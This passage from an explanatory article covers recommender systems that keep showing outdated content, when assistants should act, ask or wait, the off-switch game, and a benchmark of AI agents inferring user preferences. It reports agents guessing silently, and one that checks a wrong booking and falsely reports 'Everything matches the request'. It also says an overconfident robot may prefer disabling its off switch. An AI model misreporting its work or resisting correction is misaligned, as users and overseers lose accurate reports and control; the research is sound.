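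Distress can also look like interest. According to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, platforms want to keep users entertained, but this goal is too general to determine which post to show next. They therefore predict *engagement*, meaning measurable reactions such as clicks, likes and viewing time. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Somebody who cries over a photo of a newborn for two minutes leaves the same record as somebody who is delighted by it.

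There is some evidence of a similar confusion over anger. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values in posts from the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held. The accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15.

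Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead recommenders to show users posts that clash with their values. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply could bring the user more posts that anger them. This is a good hypothesis, but it has little data behind it so far. The study had only 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, none of whom were grieving, and replies made up just 6.8% of engagement.

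### Former partners and a cancelled wedding

Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, interviewed 19 American Facebook users about upsetting reminders of former partners. Only people who had had such an experience could take part, so the study doesn't show how common these reminders are. They came between six days and five years after the breakup. Eleven people saw them in places they shared with the former partner, such as a mutual friend's photos; ten in On This Day (a feature that brings back old posts); and six in the main News Feed.

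One man asked why memories of his former girlfriend kept appearing when he hadn't interacted with her online for almost two years. The forgetting rule from the heater example would have dropped her before then, but a feature for showing old memories can't exclude them for being old.

Blocking a former partner didn't always stop the reminders. One woman blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends, but Facebook still suggested relatives of his new girlfriend as people she might know. Pinter and colleagues use the term "social periphery" for the network of in-laws, friends and tagged photos that builds up around a relationship and stays in the data after it ends.

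Only four of the 19 had unfriended or blocked anyone, and seven were still Facebook friends with the person. Some hoped to be real friends again later. One man learned during the interview that he could block his ex-wife from On This Day but hesitated because it would hide 13 years of his life.

The journalist Lauren Goode had the same difficulty after calling off her wedding in 2019. In a 2021 Wired essay, quoted by Longreads, she described being followed by "a digital ghost, that is still getting married". She wanted apps to stop turning her photos into reminders without having to empty her albums. "I want a chisel, not a sledgehammer," she wrote, according to Pixel Envy's *The Internet Does Not Let You Forget*. An app that records only whether she deleted a photo can't detect that she wants to keep it but not be shown it.

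During the 2020 pandemic, this happened to many people at once. Longreads describes memory prompts that showed people hugging their families or at concerts while they sat at home in their pajamas. Pinter and colleagues suggest that memory features go wrong when they rely on a fixed idea of a good memory, such as a post with many comments and positive reactions. A photo of a crowded party still fits that idea when parties are impossible, because it keeps its likes. This explains the prompts better than a lack of information does, since the companies must have known about the pandemic.

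### How a feed shapes the behaviour it learns from

People can click only on what a feed shows them. If the feed is full of baby videos, a user has few chances to show that she would now prefer something else, and the system trains its next version on her clicks from that feed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how such a profile can get stuck, using a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos for the platform urging viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

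The campaign backfired. During the week of the experiment, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the group with the reminders. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, although the platform had long since stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues argue that the algorithm had underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it never got the data that would have corrected its estimate. They call this state an "inaction zone". The reminders acted as a small experiment, and people's reactions moved the algorithm out of the zone. After the campaign, feeds contained less about books and cars and more about games, anime and sports, which often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans.

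The persistence is hard to explain without some change in what the algorithm had learned, but it is less clear what that change was. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in people's feeds rose by only 0.58%, while the share of games rose by 3.89% (from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%). If the algorithm had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, celebrity entertainment should probably have risen more than games. Another possibility is that the algorithm learned from people who stayed up later and watched more of what people usually watch at that hour.

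The experiment did not involve anyone whose life had changed, but the inaction zone is a reasonable model of an outdated profile. At most one promoted video, in a feed of about 400 a day, produced a measurable change. A recommender that occasionally showed users something outside their profiles might therefore detect that their lives had changed without anyone reporting it.

Simulations can follow the loop for longer. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They then simulated two years of choices, retraining eight recommenders every month. Each simulated user took the system's suggestion with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 100%. In every case, the simulated users' consumption became more concentrated on a few favourites.

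In the simulation, users' consumption narrowed even when nobody followed the recommendations. Some narrowing was likely from the start, because the simulated users drew 40% of their own options from things they had chosen before and another 40% from whatever was popular. After two years, those who relied fully on recommendations often consumed a wider variety of things than those who ignored them. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that recommendations narrow people's tastes.

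The training data could include outdated habits. After the first year, the researchers trained each recommender on the latest twelve months of data plus the original data, which they never removed. If someone had bought nappies in those first months, the purchases would still have been in the training data two years later.

Such results also depend on how similarity between users is measured. Chaney and colleagues (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, concluded from simulations that the feedback loop makes users behave more alike and leaves them worse off. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) repeated the comparison with a different measure of similarity and found that two common kinds of algorithm made users less alike than an ideal recommender that always served their true preferences did.

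### Do clicks show what people want?

The clicks behind an outdated profile may have been poor evidence of what the user wanted even at the time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that clicks often are, even when a platform cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

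In their model, a user has two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts to the current item, and with probability p it carries the user straight on to the next. Otherwise the thoughtful one decides whether to stay. After each item, the thoughtful one still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still take up time. Let v be the average value of an item the user wants, and W the value of spending that time elsewhere. It follows that

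average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line comes from the items the user wanted, and the second from the items they watched because they couldn't stop. With invented figures of v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Items the user wants, on average | Chance that an item pulls them on (p) | Average session | Net benefit |
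|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11 items | 9 |
| 10 | 90% | 19 items | 1 |
| 18 | 50% | 19 items | 17 |
| 10 | 95% | 29 items, if they came at all | −9 |

The second and third users have equally long sessions, but one gets almost nothing out of them. A platform that measures only time can't tell them apart. In the last row, the user's thoughtful side foresees a loss, so the user stays away. The platform would see engagement rise with each more compulsive design until the user suddenly quit.

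In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, someone who has decided to stop looking at wedding dresses may still watch a video about them when it appears. The researchers still consider engagement useful for some content, where watching reflects what users want and a recommender can safely offer more.

Milli and colleagues tested for this gap among 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

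Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also contained 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. These differences are small, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

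A recommender could instead rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The re-sorted feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to re-sort, so a real platform might find more civil posts from the other side.

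Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over answers, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Answers are also much scarcer than clicks, so a platform has to guess most of them. Answers can also go out of date. If Facebook had asked Brockell in October 2018 whether she wanted to see more about babies, she might well have said yes, and a system that gave her answer extra weight would have been even slower to stop. Platforms can use both behaviour and answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can increase the number of users who stay.

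### Does pressing "See less" work?

Users who don't want to wait for the algorithm to adjust can ask to see less of a topic. Meta, which owns Facebook, tells people who choose "See less" for an advertising topic that "you won't get as many ads about that topic". *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) tested this promise with 201 Facebook users and two topics, parenting and body weight control. Participants shared the ads they saw in three rounds about a week apart. In the second round, a randomly chosen half marked "See less" for their topic. The number of ads on these topics did not fall significantly.

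The control was less effective for some participants who belonged to a topic's typical audience. For parenting, the researchers defined that audience as women aged 25 to 45, who are also most likely to need the control after losing a pregnancy.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that the button was designed for an older way of selling ads. It stops advertisers from targeting people by their interest in a topic, but Meta now also offers advertisers an AI system that finds an audience by itself, using people's browsing, past purchases and the reactions of similar users. If no advertiser has selected "parenting", the button has nothing to block. The study did not compare results from before and after this change, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

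The study also tested the button under harder conditions than most grieving users would create. Many participants saw no ads on their topic at first (62 of 110 for parenting and 79 of 91 for body weight), so the researchers asked them to visit advertisers' websites, both before and after some participants pressed the button. Some people were therefore asking for fewer parenting ads while browsing shops for parents. A woman who avoids such shops might have more success. Only 46 people pressed the button for parenting and 28 for body weight, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It is decent evidence against a large, immediate effect, which is what someone in Brockell's position would want.

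An option to hide ads also helps only if it covers the right topic. In 2018, according to The Mighty, Facebook let people hide ads about alcohol, pets and parenting. Brockell could have used the parenting option, but there was none for someone who had just cancelled a wedding.

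## When should a system act, ask or do nothing?

A system should need more evidence about a person's habits before making a purchase than before showing an advertisement, because a wrong purchase does more damage. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to calculate how much more evidence is needed.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

Let G be a goal that the user may have, such as wanting the heater on, and let p be the probability that they have it, given the evidence. (For a habit, p comes from an update rule like the ones for the bathroom heater.) The system can take the action A or not, and the user can have the goal or not, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected utilities of acting and not acting are

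acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

not acting = p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

Opening a dialogue, D, adds two more outcomes, because the system may ask somebody who has the goal or somebody who doesn't:

asking = p × u(D, G) + (1 − p) × u(D, not G)

The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against p, and the system should choose the option with the highest value. Doing nothing is best when p is low, and acting is best when p is high. Asking is usually best in between, because a needless question is typically better than an unwanted action, but asking first is typically worse than just doing what the user wanted.

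Two thresholds therefore divide the range of p into waiting, asking and acting. Setting neighbouring lines equal gives the same formula for both:

threshold = harm / (harm + gain)

Here, harm is how much worse the bolder option is when the user doesn't have the goal, and gain is how much better it is when they do. The bolder option is asking instead of waiting at the lower threshold, and acting instead of asking at the upper one.

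The thresholds depend on the user's situation. The threshold for acting should be higher when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted window is more annoying then. It should be lower when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help matters more.

### LookOut, the calendar assistant

Horvitz applied the method in LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook email. When the user opened a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages estimated the probability that the user would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit or save. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked first. In one mode, it did this through an animated character that spoke and listened for an answer. When the probability was low, LookOut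 did nothing, though the user could always click an icon to start it.

If the user ignored the question, LookOut's character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut therefore treated silence as a no, whereas TomTom's navigation device treats 12 seconds of silence as a yes. When a message was too vague to identify a day, LookOut also reduced the harm of a poor guess by doing less, showing the whole week instead of picking a day.

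In the university lecture *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu says that LookOut was a research prototype that never shipped, but that products such as Gmail now follow the same pattern when they detect events in email. Horvitz studied how long people like to read a message before help appears, but he did not report a comparison between LookOut and a simpler program. His paper makes a good case for the method but does not show that users were better off with it.

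*PRISM* (2026) estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely they would be to accept it. It sets its threshold for offering help according to how harmful false alarms and missed chances would be, and reasons for longer only when a case is close to that threshold.

### A worked example

The method is easier to follow with losses in place of utilities. Let a missed chance to help cost 1, a question cost a, and a wrong action cost c. A correct action costs nothing, and neither does correctly doing nothing. The expected losses are then

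acting = (1 − p) × c

asking = a

waiting = p

Acting beats asking when p > 1 − a/c, and asking beats waiting when p > a.

Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 0.2, missing a chance to help as a loss of 1, and preheating a room nobody wants warm as a loss of 2. If the system is 80% sure the user wants the room warm, the expected loss is 0.4 from acting, 0.2 from asking and 0.8 from waiting, so it should ask. It should preheat without asking only when it is more than 90% sure. For an order that the user can't cancel or return, the loss from a mistake might be 20, and the system would have to be more than 99% sure to act without asking. At 98%, it should still ask, because the expected loss from placing the order would be twice the loss from asking.

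The range of p in which the system should ask shrinks from both ends as the burden of asking, a, increases, and it disappears when a reaches c/(1 + c). At or above that value of a, the system should act when p is above c/(1 + c) and do nothing otherwise.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong action (c) | Cost of a question (a) | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a route on the car's screen | 0.1 | 0.2 | p below 0.09 | Never | p above 0.09 |
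| Preheat a room | 2 | 0.2 | p below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | p above 0.9 |
| Preheat a room when the question would wake the owner | 2 | 0.7 | p below 0.67 | Never | p above 0.67 |
| Place an order that the user can't undo | 20 | 0.2 | p below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.99 | p above 0.99 |

The first row explains why a car can reasonably show a route on fairly weak evidence. The third row is harder to accept, because it implies that if asking means waking somebody, the system should act on a 70% guess that it would otherwise have asked about.

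The example assumes that the answer removes all doubt about what the user wants. More generally, a question is useful only to the extent that its answer improves what the system does next. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this principle to decide when to stop asking. The agent weighs how much each possible question would improve its action against the burden of asking it, and acts once no question is worth asking.

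*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on simulated cooking tasks where the user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Without any examples of other users' preferences, an assistant using the rule satisfied about half of the preferences. This was nearly as many as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions.

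The researchers also tried the rule on ambiguous questions in a version where the user could correct wrong answers. Their method then asked less and relied more on corrections, which makes sense because an easy correction lowers c. But the simulated user reviewed every answer, and the owner of a heater does not, so an "off" button justifies acting with less certainty only to the extent that the owner uses it. Suppose c is 0.1 when the owner notices a mistake and switches the heater off, and 2 when they don't notice. If they notice half of the mistakes, the average c is 1.05 and the threshold for acting falls from 0.9 to 0.81. If they notice one in twenty, the threshold stays at about 0.9.

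### When should a system ask again?

One remedy for silent breaks is to let p fall with time unless the system gets new evidence.

Suppose a habit held with probability 0.97 when the user last confirmed it, and that it has a 0.005 chance of ending on each day the system gets no evidence. After t days,

p = 0.97 × 0.995^t

Fourteen days after the user confirms a heating schedule, the probability that it still suits them is 0.904. After 15 days it is just under 0.9, the minimum for preheating, so the system should ask whether to keep the schedule. The system that places orders needs a probability of 0.99. Even a fresh confirmation gives only 0.97, so that system should ask every time.

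Fifteen days is probably too long, because the rule counts only the mistake that a question might prevent today, and an answer also prevents mistakes on later days. If each answer restores p to 0.97, the average daily loss is lowest when the system asks about every five days (0.107, compared with 0.136 for every fifteen). The improvement is modest for three times as many questions, and a designer who doubted the figure for *a* would have good reason to keep the longer interval. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limitation, because it looks only one step ahead.

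Some recent designs for AI assistants account for this kind of ageing. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that stores each preference with a validity period. It also separates exceptions from routines, so if the user says "only sixty dollars tonight", that limit applies to tonight's task and the usual limit of forty stays in the profile. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) proposes that an assistant ask the user about an expired preference when it is unclear whether it still holds and reusing it would have real consequences. This matches the calculation, in which an old preference matters more as c rises.

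### Which numbers are guesses?

All of them are, in this example. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the fifteen-day interval.

| Input changed | Threshold for acting | Days until the system should ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 15 |
| Chance of the habit ending: 0.001 a day | 0.90 | 75 |
| Chance of the habit ending: 0.02 a day | 0.90 | 4 |
| Probability after confirmation: 0.92 | 0.90 | 5 |
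| Cost of a question: 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Cost of a question: 0.4 | 0.80 | 39 |
| Cost of a wrong action: 1 | 0.80 | 39 |
| Cost of a wrong action: 20 | 0.99 | Asks every time |

The daily chance that a habit ends matters a great deal, but there is little data for estimating it. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a study of preferences inferred from online behaviour, people kept returning to the same category in 77% of 1,554 long-running patterns. This suggests that most interests last and a sizeable minority don't, but without a common time span the figure can't be converted into a daily rate. The rate must also differ between habits, since a preference for non-dairy milk because of an allergy should outlast a gym schedule.

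How much a question burdens a user depends on what else needs their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several tasks that share one person, so searching for an answer on one task leaves the person free to help with another. A household's thermostat, car and speaker also share people, but each would normally estimate the burden of its questions as if it were the only device asking.

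The designer also makes a less obvious guess about what silence means. The fifteen-day figure treats a day without an override as no evidence. If the designer instead assumes that the user would override one in five unwanted actions and never a wanted one, each day without an override counts slightly in favour of the habit. This more than offsets the ageing, so p rises to about 0.98 and the system never asks again. Even an assumed rate of one in twenty would keep p just above 0.9 indefinitely. This is the same error as in the heater example, where silence counted as approval. It would be safer to count an event as confirmation only if the user must have noticed it.

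### Why an unsure machine has reason to defer

So far, asking has been treated as an inconvenience justified by the mistakes it prevents. A related result in AI safety explains why a machine would leave a decision to a person at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The action's value to the person is U, which may be negative, and the value of switching off is 0.

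A perfectly rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), and the robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

The benefit of letting a person switch the robot off is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, the value of its action to that person. The benefit comes from preventing actions that would have done harm.

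With the preheating figures, U is 1 if the user wants the heat and −2 if they don't. For p above two thirds, Δ is 2 × (1 − p), which is 0.2 at p = 0.9, 0.02 at p = 0.99, and zero when the robot is certain. The penalty for asking in the worked example is also 0.2. Horvitz's upper threshold is the point where the benefit of the user's answer no longer exceeds the penalty for asking. The off-switch game is the same calculation with no penalty for asking.

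Real people sometimes make the wrong choice, which weakens the case for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

where s measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. The first term is what the robot learns from a person whose choices follow their interests. The second is what it would lose if corrections came at random. When the robot is certain, σ² is zero and only the loss remains. It then has no reason to defer to anybody who ever makes mistakes.

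The variance in this formula describes the robot's belief, which may be wrong, so a robot with false confidence has as little reason to defer as one with good grounds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A thermostat that has counted months of silence as approval will stop asking for the same reason, though the user can still turn its dial.

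A system can also be wrongly confident because its model leaves out something the person cares about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that inferred a person's preferences from orders. Robots whose models lacked features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, while robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more. The same problem could arise for the woman who kept her house cool for her rabbits. ThermoCoach's sensors detected people, so a system that relied on them could easily treat her overrides as mistakes.

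The game is much simpler than a home because it has only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might prefer to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. A log of past behaviour is one such source, and it may mislead a habit-based system when the user's wants have changed.

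The user and the assistant may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code fits. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user has to answer without knowing which version the code fits. In such cases, going ahead without asking is sometimes best, even when the user is fully rational. A better question would give the user that information, but the game restricts what they can tell each other.

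### Objections to the calculation

Nobody knows the utilities of a warm bathroom, and a formula with invented inputs may look more precise than it is. Horvitz answers that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, as LookOut allowed, and that any threshold implies some set of utilities anyway. The heater switched on whenever its estimate passed 0.5 and never asked, which implied that heating an empty bathroom was exactly as bad as leaving somebody cold. If designers write the utilities down, people can question assumptions like this one.

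People also seem to make this trade-off without calculating anything. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 participants to imagine requests, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets or breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, and rate how likely they were to ask a clarifying question first. Uncertainty about what the speaker meant raised the rating by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, while more serious consequences for a mistake raised it by about 4.5. Going from two possible actions to three made no difference. The results support the general idea more than the exact formula, and they come from what people said they would do.

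The objection is harder to answer when the stakes are high. Doubling c from 20 to 40 raises the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995, which over 250 mornings means 1.25 mistakes instead of 2.5. A household could not check whether its system was that accurate, so when the threshold is this high, it is more sensible for the system to ask every time.

A high probability that the user wants something isn't permission to do it either. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a model that infers what the user wants from behaviour but keeps a separate record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent or withdrawal can change that record. A system that is 99.5% sure somebody wants their usual order would still need their permission to spend the money. This seems right, and it also covers cases where the estimated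 probability is badly wrong.

Questions have side effects too. They interrupt people, a burden that researchers have measured, and they can steer the answer. "Heating on at 6:30 as usual?" presents the old habit as normal, and agreeing takes one tap. Liz, the ThermoCoach participant, activated a schedule without noticing that it included 83°F. Annoyance can be counted in *a*, and if *a* is high enough, the system shouldn't ask. Steering is harder to include because it makes the answer less reliable. But acting without asking steers people even more strongly, since they then have to undo something to get what they want.

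Finally, someone who has said yes to the same question on fifty mornings may say yes on the fifty-first without reading it. Suppose the user approves one unwanted action in ten. The expected loss from asking is then a + 0.1 × (1 − p) × c. For the order with c = 20, asking beats waiting only when p is above 0.73, up from 0.2. A careless yes to an irreversible order does a lot of harm, so the system should often not suggest the order at all. For preheating, the lower threshold rises only from 0.2 to 0.33. Asking less often would probably help, because people are less likely to answer out of habit when they see a question once a month.

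### Would people want a shop that orders for them?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies similar reasoning to shopping. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014), he argues that the case for making people choose depends largely on what he calls the costs of decisions and the costs of errors, which correspond roughly to a and c. He adds the value of learning, since people develop their preferences partly by choosing. He also argues that forcing people to choose when they would rather not can itself be paternalistic. His later article, *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)* (Sunstein, 2017), again makes the answer depend on costs and benefits.

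Sunstein tested these ideas on *predictive shopping*, in which a seller uses data about people's past choices to send them things before they order. Reading the Markets' *Sunstein, Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), a review of his book, describes a nationwide survey about a bookseller that knows which books its customers will buy. The bookseller sends the books and bills the customers, who can return any they don't want. Of the respondents, 71% disapproved of enrolling people automatically, and 59% said they would not sign up voluntarily.

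The majority's refusal is striking because the seller in the question predicts so well and takes returns. But the survey asked about an imaginary service, and about books, which many people enjoy choosing. In the loss example, that enjoyment makes *a*, the loss from asking, negative, so acting can never beat asking, however sure the seller is. The formula also leaves out other reasons for refusing, such as distrust of a seller who profits from sending more. Sunstein adds that predictions extrapolate from the past and tastes change, which is the reason that matters most for habits. Still, about four in ten did not refuse, so a service that people join voluntarily might suit a large minority.

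New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice* considers Sunstein "far too cautious" about defaults based on personal data, because delegating decisions frees time for more important things. How much time depends on the purchase. Sunstein sorts purchases by whether choosing is difficult and whether it is enjoyable, and finds the case for automatic buying strongest when choosing is difficult and dull, as with health insurance and retirement plans. Household staples are dull but easy to choose, so automating them saves little time. But staples are also what a record of habits predicts best, because people buy milk every week, while most choose a retirement plan only a few times in their lives.

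## Do today's AI agents know when a habit is not enough?

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by operating software, such as booking a table through a phone's apps. Unlike a thermostat, they can read a long record of what the user has done and ask about anything in ordinary language. But they often act on a user's old habit or an app's default setting when they should have asked.

### What developers tell their models

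The companies that build these models publish guidance on when to assume and when to ask. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under this guidance, the model should avoid such mistakes by working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate".

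OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" covers how the model should use past conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people want. A record of a user's habits is evidence of this kind.

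The revision may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also says Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

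Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "genuinely ambiguous" leave the model to judge how sure it has to be before acting. That is reasonable in a general document, since the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. But it means only tests can show what threshold the models actually use.

### A test that separates inferring from asking

The most detailed test so far is *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Apple and Ohio State University. It uses a simulated iPhone with 26 apps for things like restaurant bookings, taxi rides, banking and workouts. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and a log of 3,051 events lists what Jordan has done on it.

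An agent reads the log and then gets one of 130 requests, each missing at least one detail. Each missing detail is either *inferable*, meaning the log clearly supports it, or *ask-only*, meaning it appears nowhere in the log and the agent can get it only from the user. For example, if Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log, but not the time or the number of people. In 76 of the 130 requests, at least one missing detail is ask-only.

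The agent can send messages to a simulated user, a second language model that has the answers but gives them only when asked. For information the agent can get only by asking, the researchers chose answers that differed, where possible, from the values already filled in on the app's form, so that an agent would rarely succeed by leaving the form unchanged.

Ning and colleagues score the actions and the choices separately. If the agent books a table, it gets credit for the booking even if it picked the wrong restaurant. A task counts as a success only if every action and every choice is right. Two further measures cover the questions:

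asking recall = ask-only details the agent asked for / all ask-only details

asking precision = ask-only details the agent asked for / all details it asked for

An agent that never asks has zero recall, while one that asks about everything has high recall but low precision. Precision falls when an agent asks for a detail already in the log, asks an irrelevant question or repeats a question.

The researchers tested seven agents, based on models from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen):

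| Agent | Required actions completed | Tasks fully successful | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Asking recall | Asking precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
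| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of the tasks. The recall and precision figures all fit a total of 113 details that agents could learn only by asking. If that total is right, Opus 5 asked for 50 of them and made 26 unnecessary requests, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for only 12.

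The agents misjudged whether they needed to ask. Their instructions were to ask or confirm, rather than guess, whenever a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently from the information they had about the user. When they did ask, nearly all of their questions were clear and answerable.

Agents also had trouble inferring habits from the log. The average task has about two inferable details. If an agent gets each one right 76% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right in only about 58% of tasks. That figure doesn't account for details the agent can only learn by asking the user.

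Agents could learn some details only by asking the user, but some agents got more of these right than they asked about. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of them and got 39% right. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, but lucky guesses probably account for much of the gap. Guessing might work more often on a real phone, because app designers choose defaults that suit many people, and the researchers deliberately avoided such defaults. A user could then go for weeks without noticing that the agent never asks.

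### Silent guesses and silent defaults

Ning and colleagues went through the failed tasks of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B by hand. At least 84% of each agent's failures included a mistake about what the user wanted. The researchers sorted these mistakes by where the agent should have got the detail and by whether it had noticed that something was missing:

| | The agent never considers the detail | The agent considers it and gets it wrong |
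|---|---|---|
| Ask-only | *Silent default*: it books a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in | *Silent guess*: it orders a car with too few seats for five people, assuming that "with friends" means four at most |
| Inferable | *Missed inference*: it books a Japanese restaurant without the bar seat the user usually picks at such places | *Wrong inference*: it records a run for a user who has switched to cycling |

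Of the two ask-only errors, silent guesses may be easier to prevent than silent defaults, because the agent's reasoning contains signs of doubt before a silent guess but not before a silent default. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning often included the question "should I ask?" followed by a justification for guessing. A developer could look for such moments and make the agent stop.

The Japanese restaurant booking also shows that an agent's own checks may not catch its mistakes. Jordan wanted a table for three at 7:30. The agent left the party size at two, took the first free slot at 7:00, reviewed the booking and concluded, "Everything matches the request." Someone who read only that sentence would have no reason to suspect an error.

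### The usual morning workout

One of the wrong inferences is a clear case of preference drift. Jordan asked the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout". Jordan had usually gone running in the morning, but between July 27 and August 11 the log lists seven morning bike rides and one morning hike. The last four of these workouts were all the same coastal ride, starting between 6:15 and 6:45.

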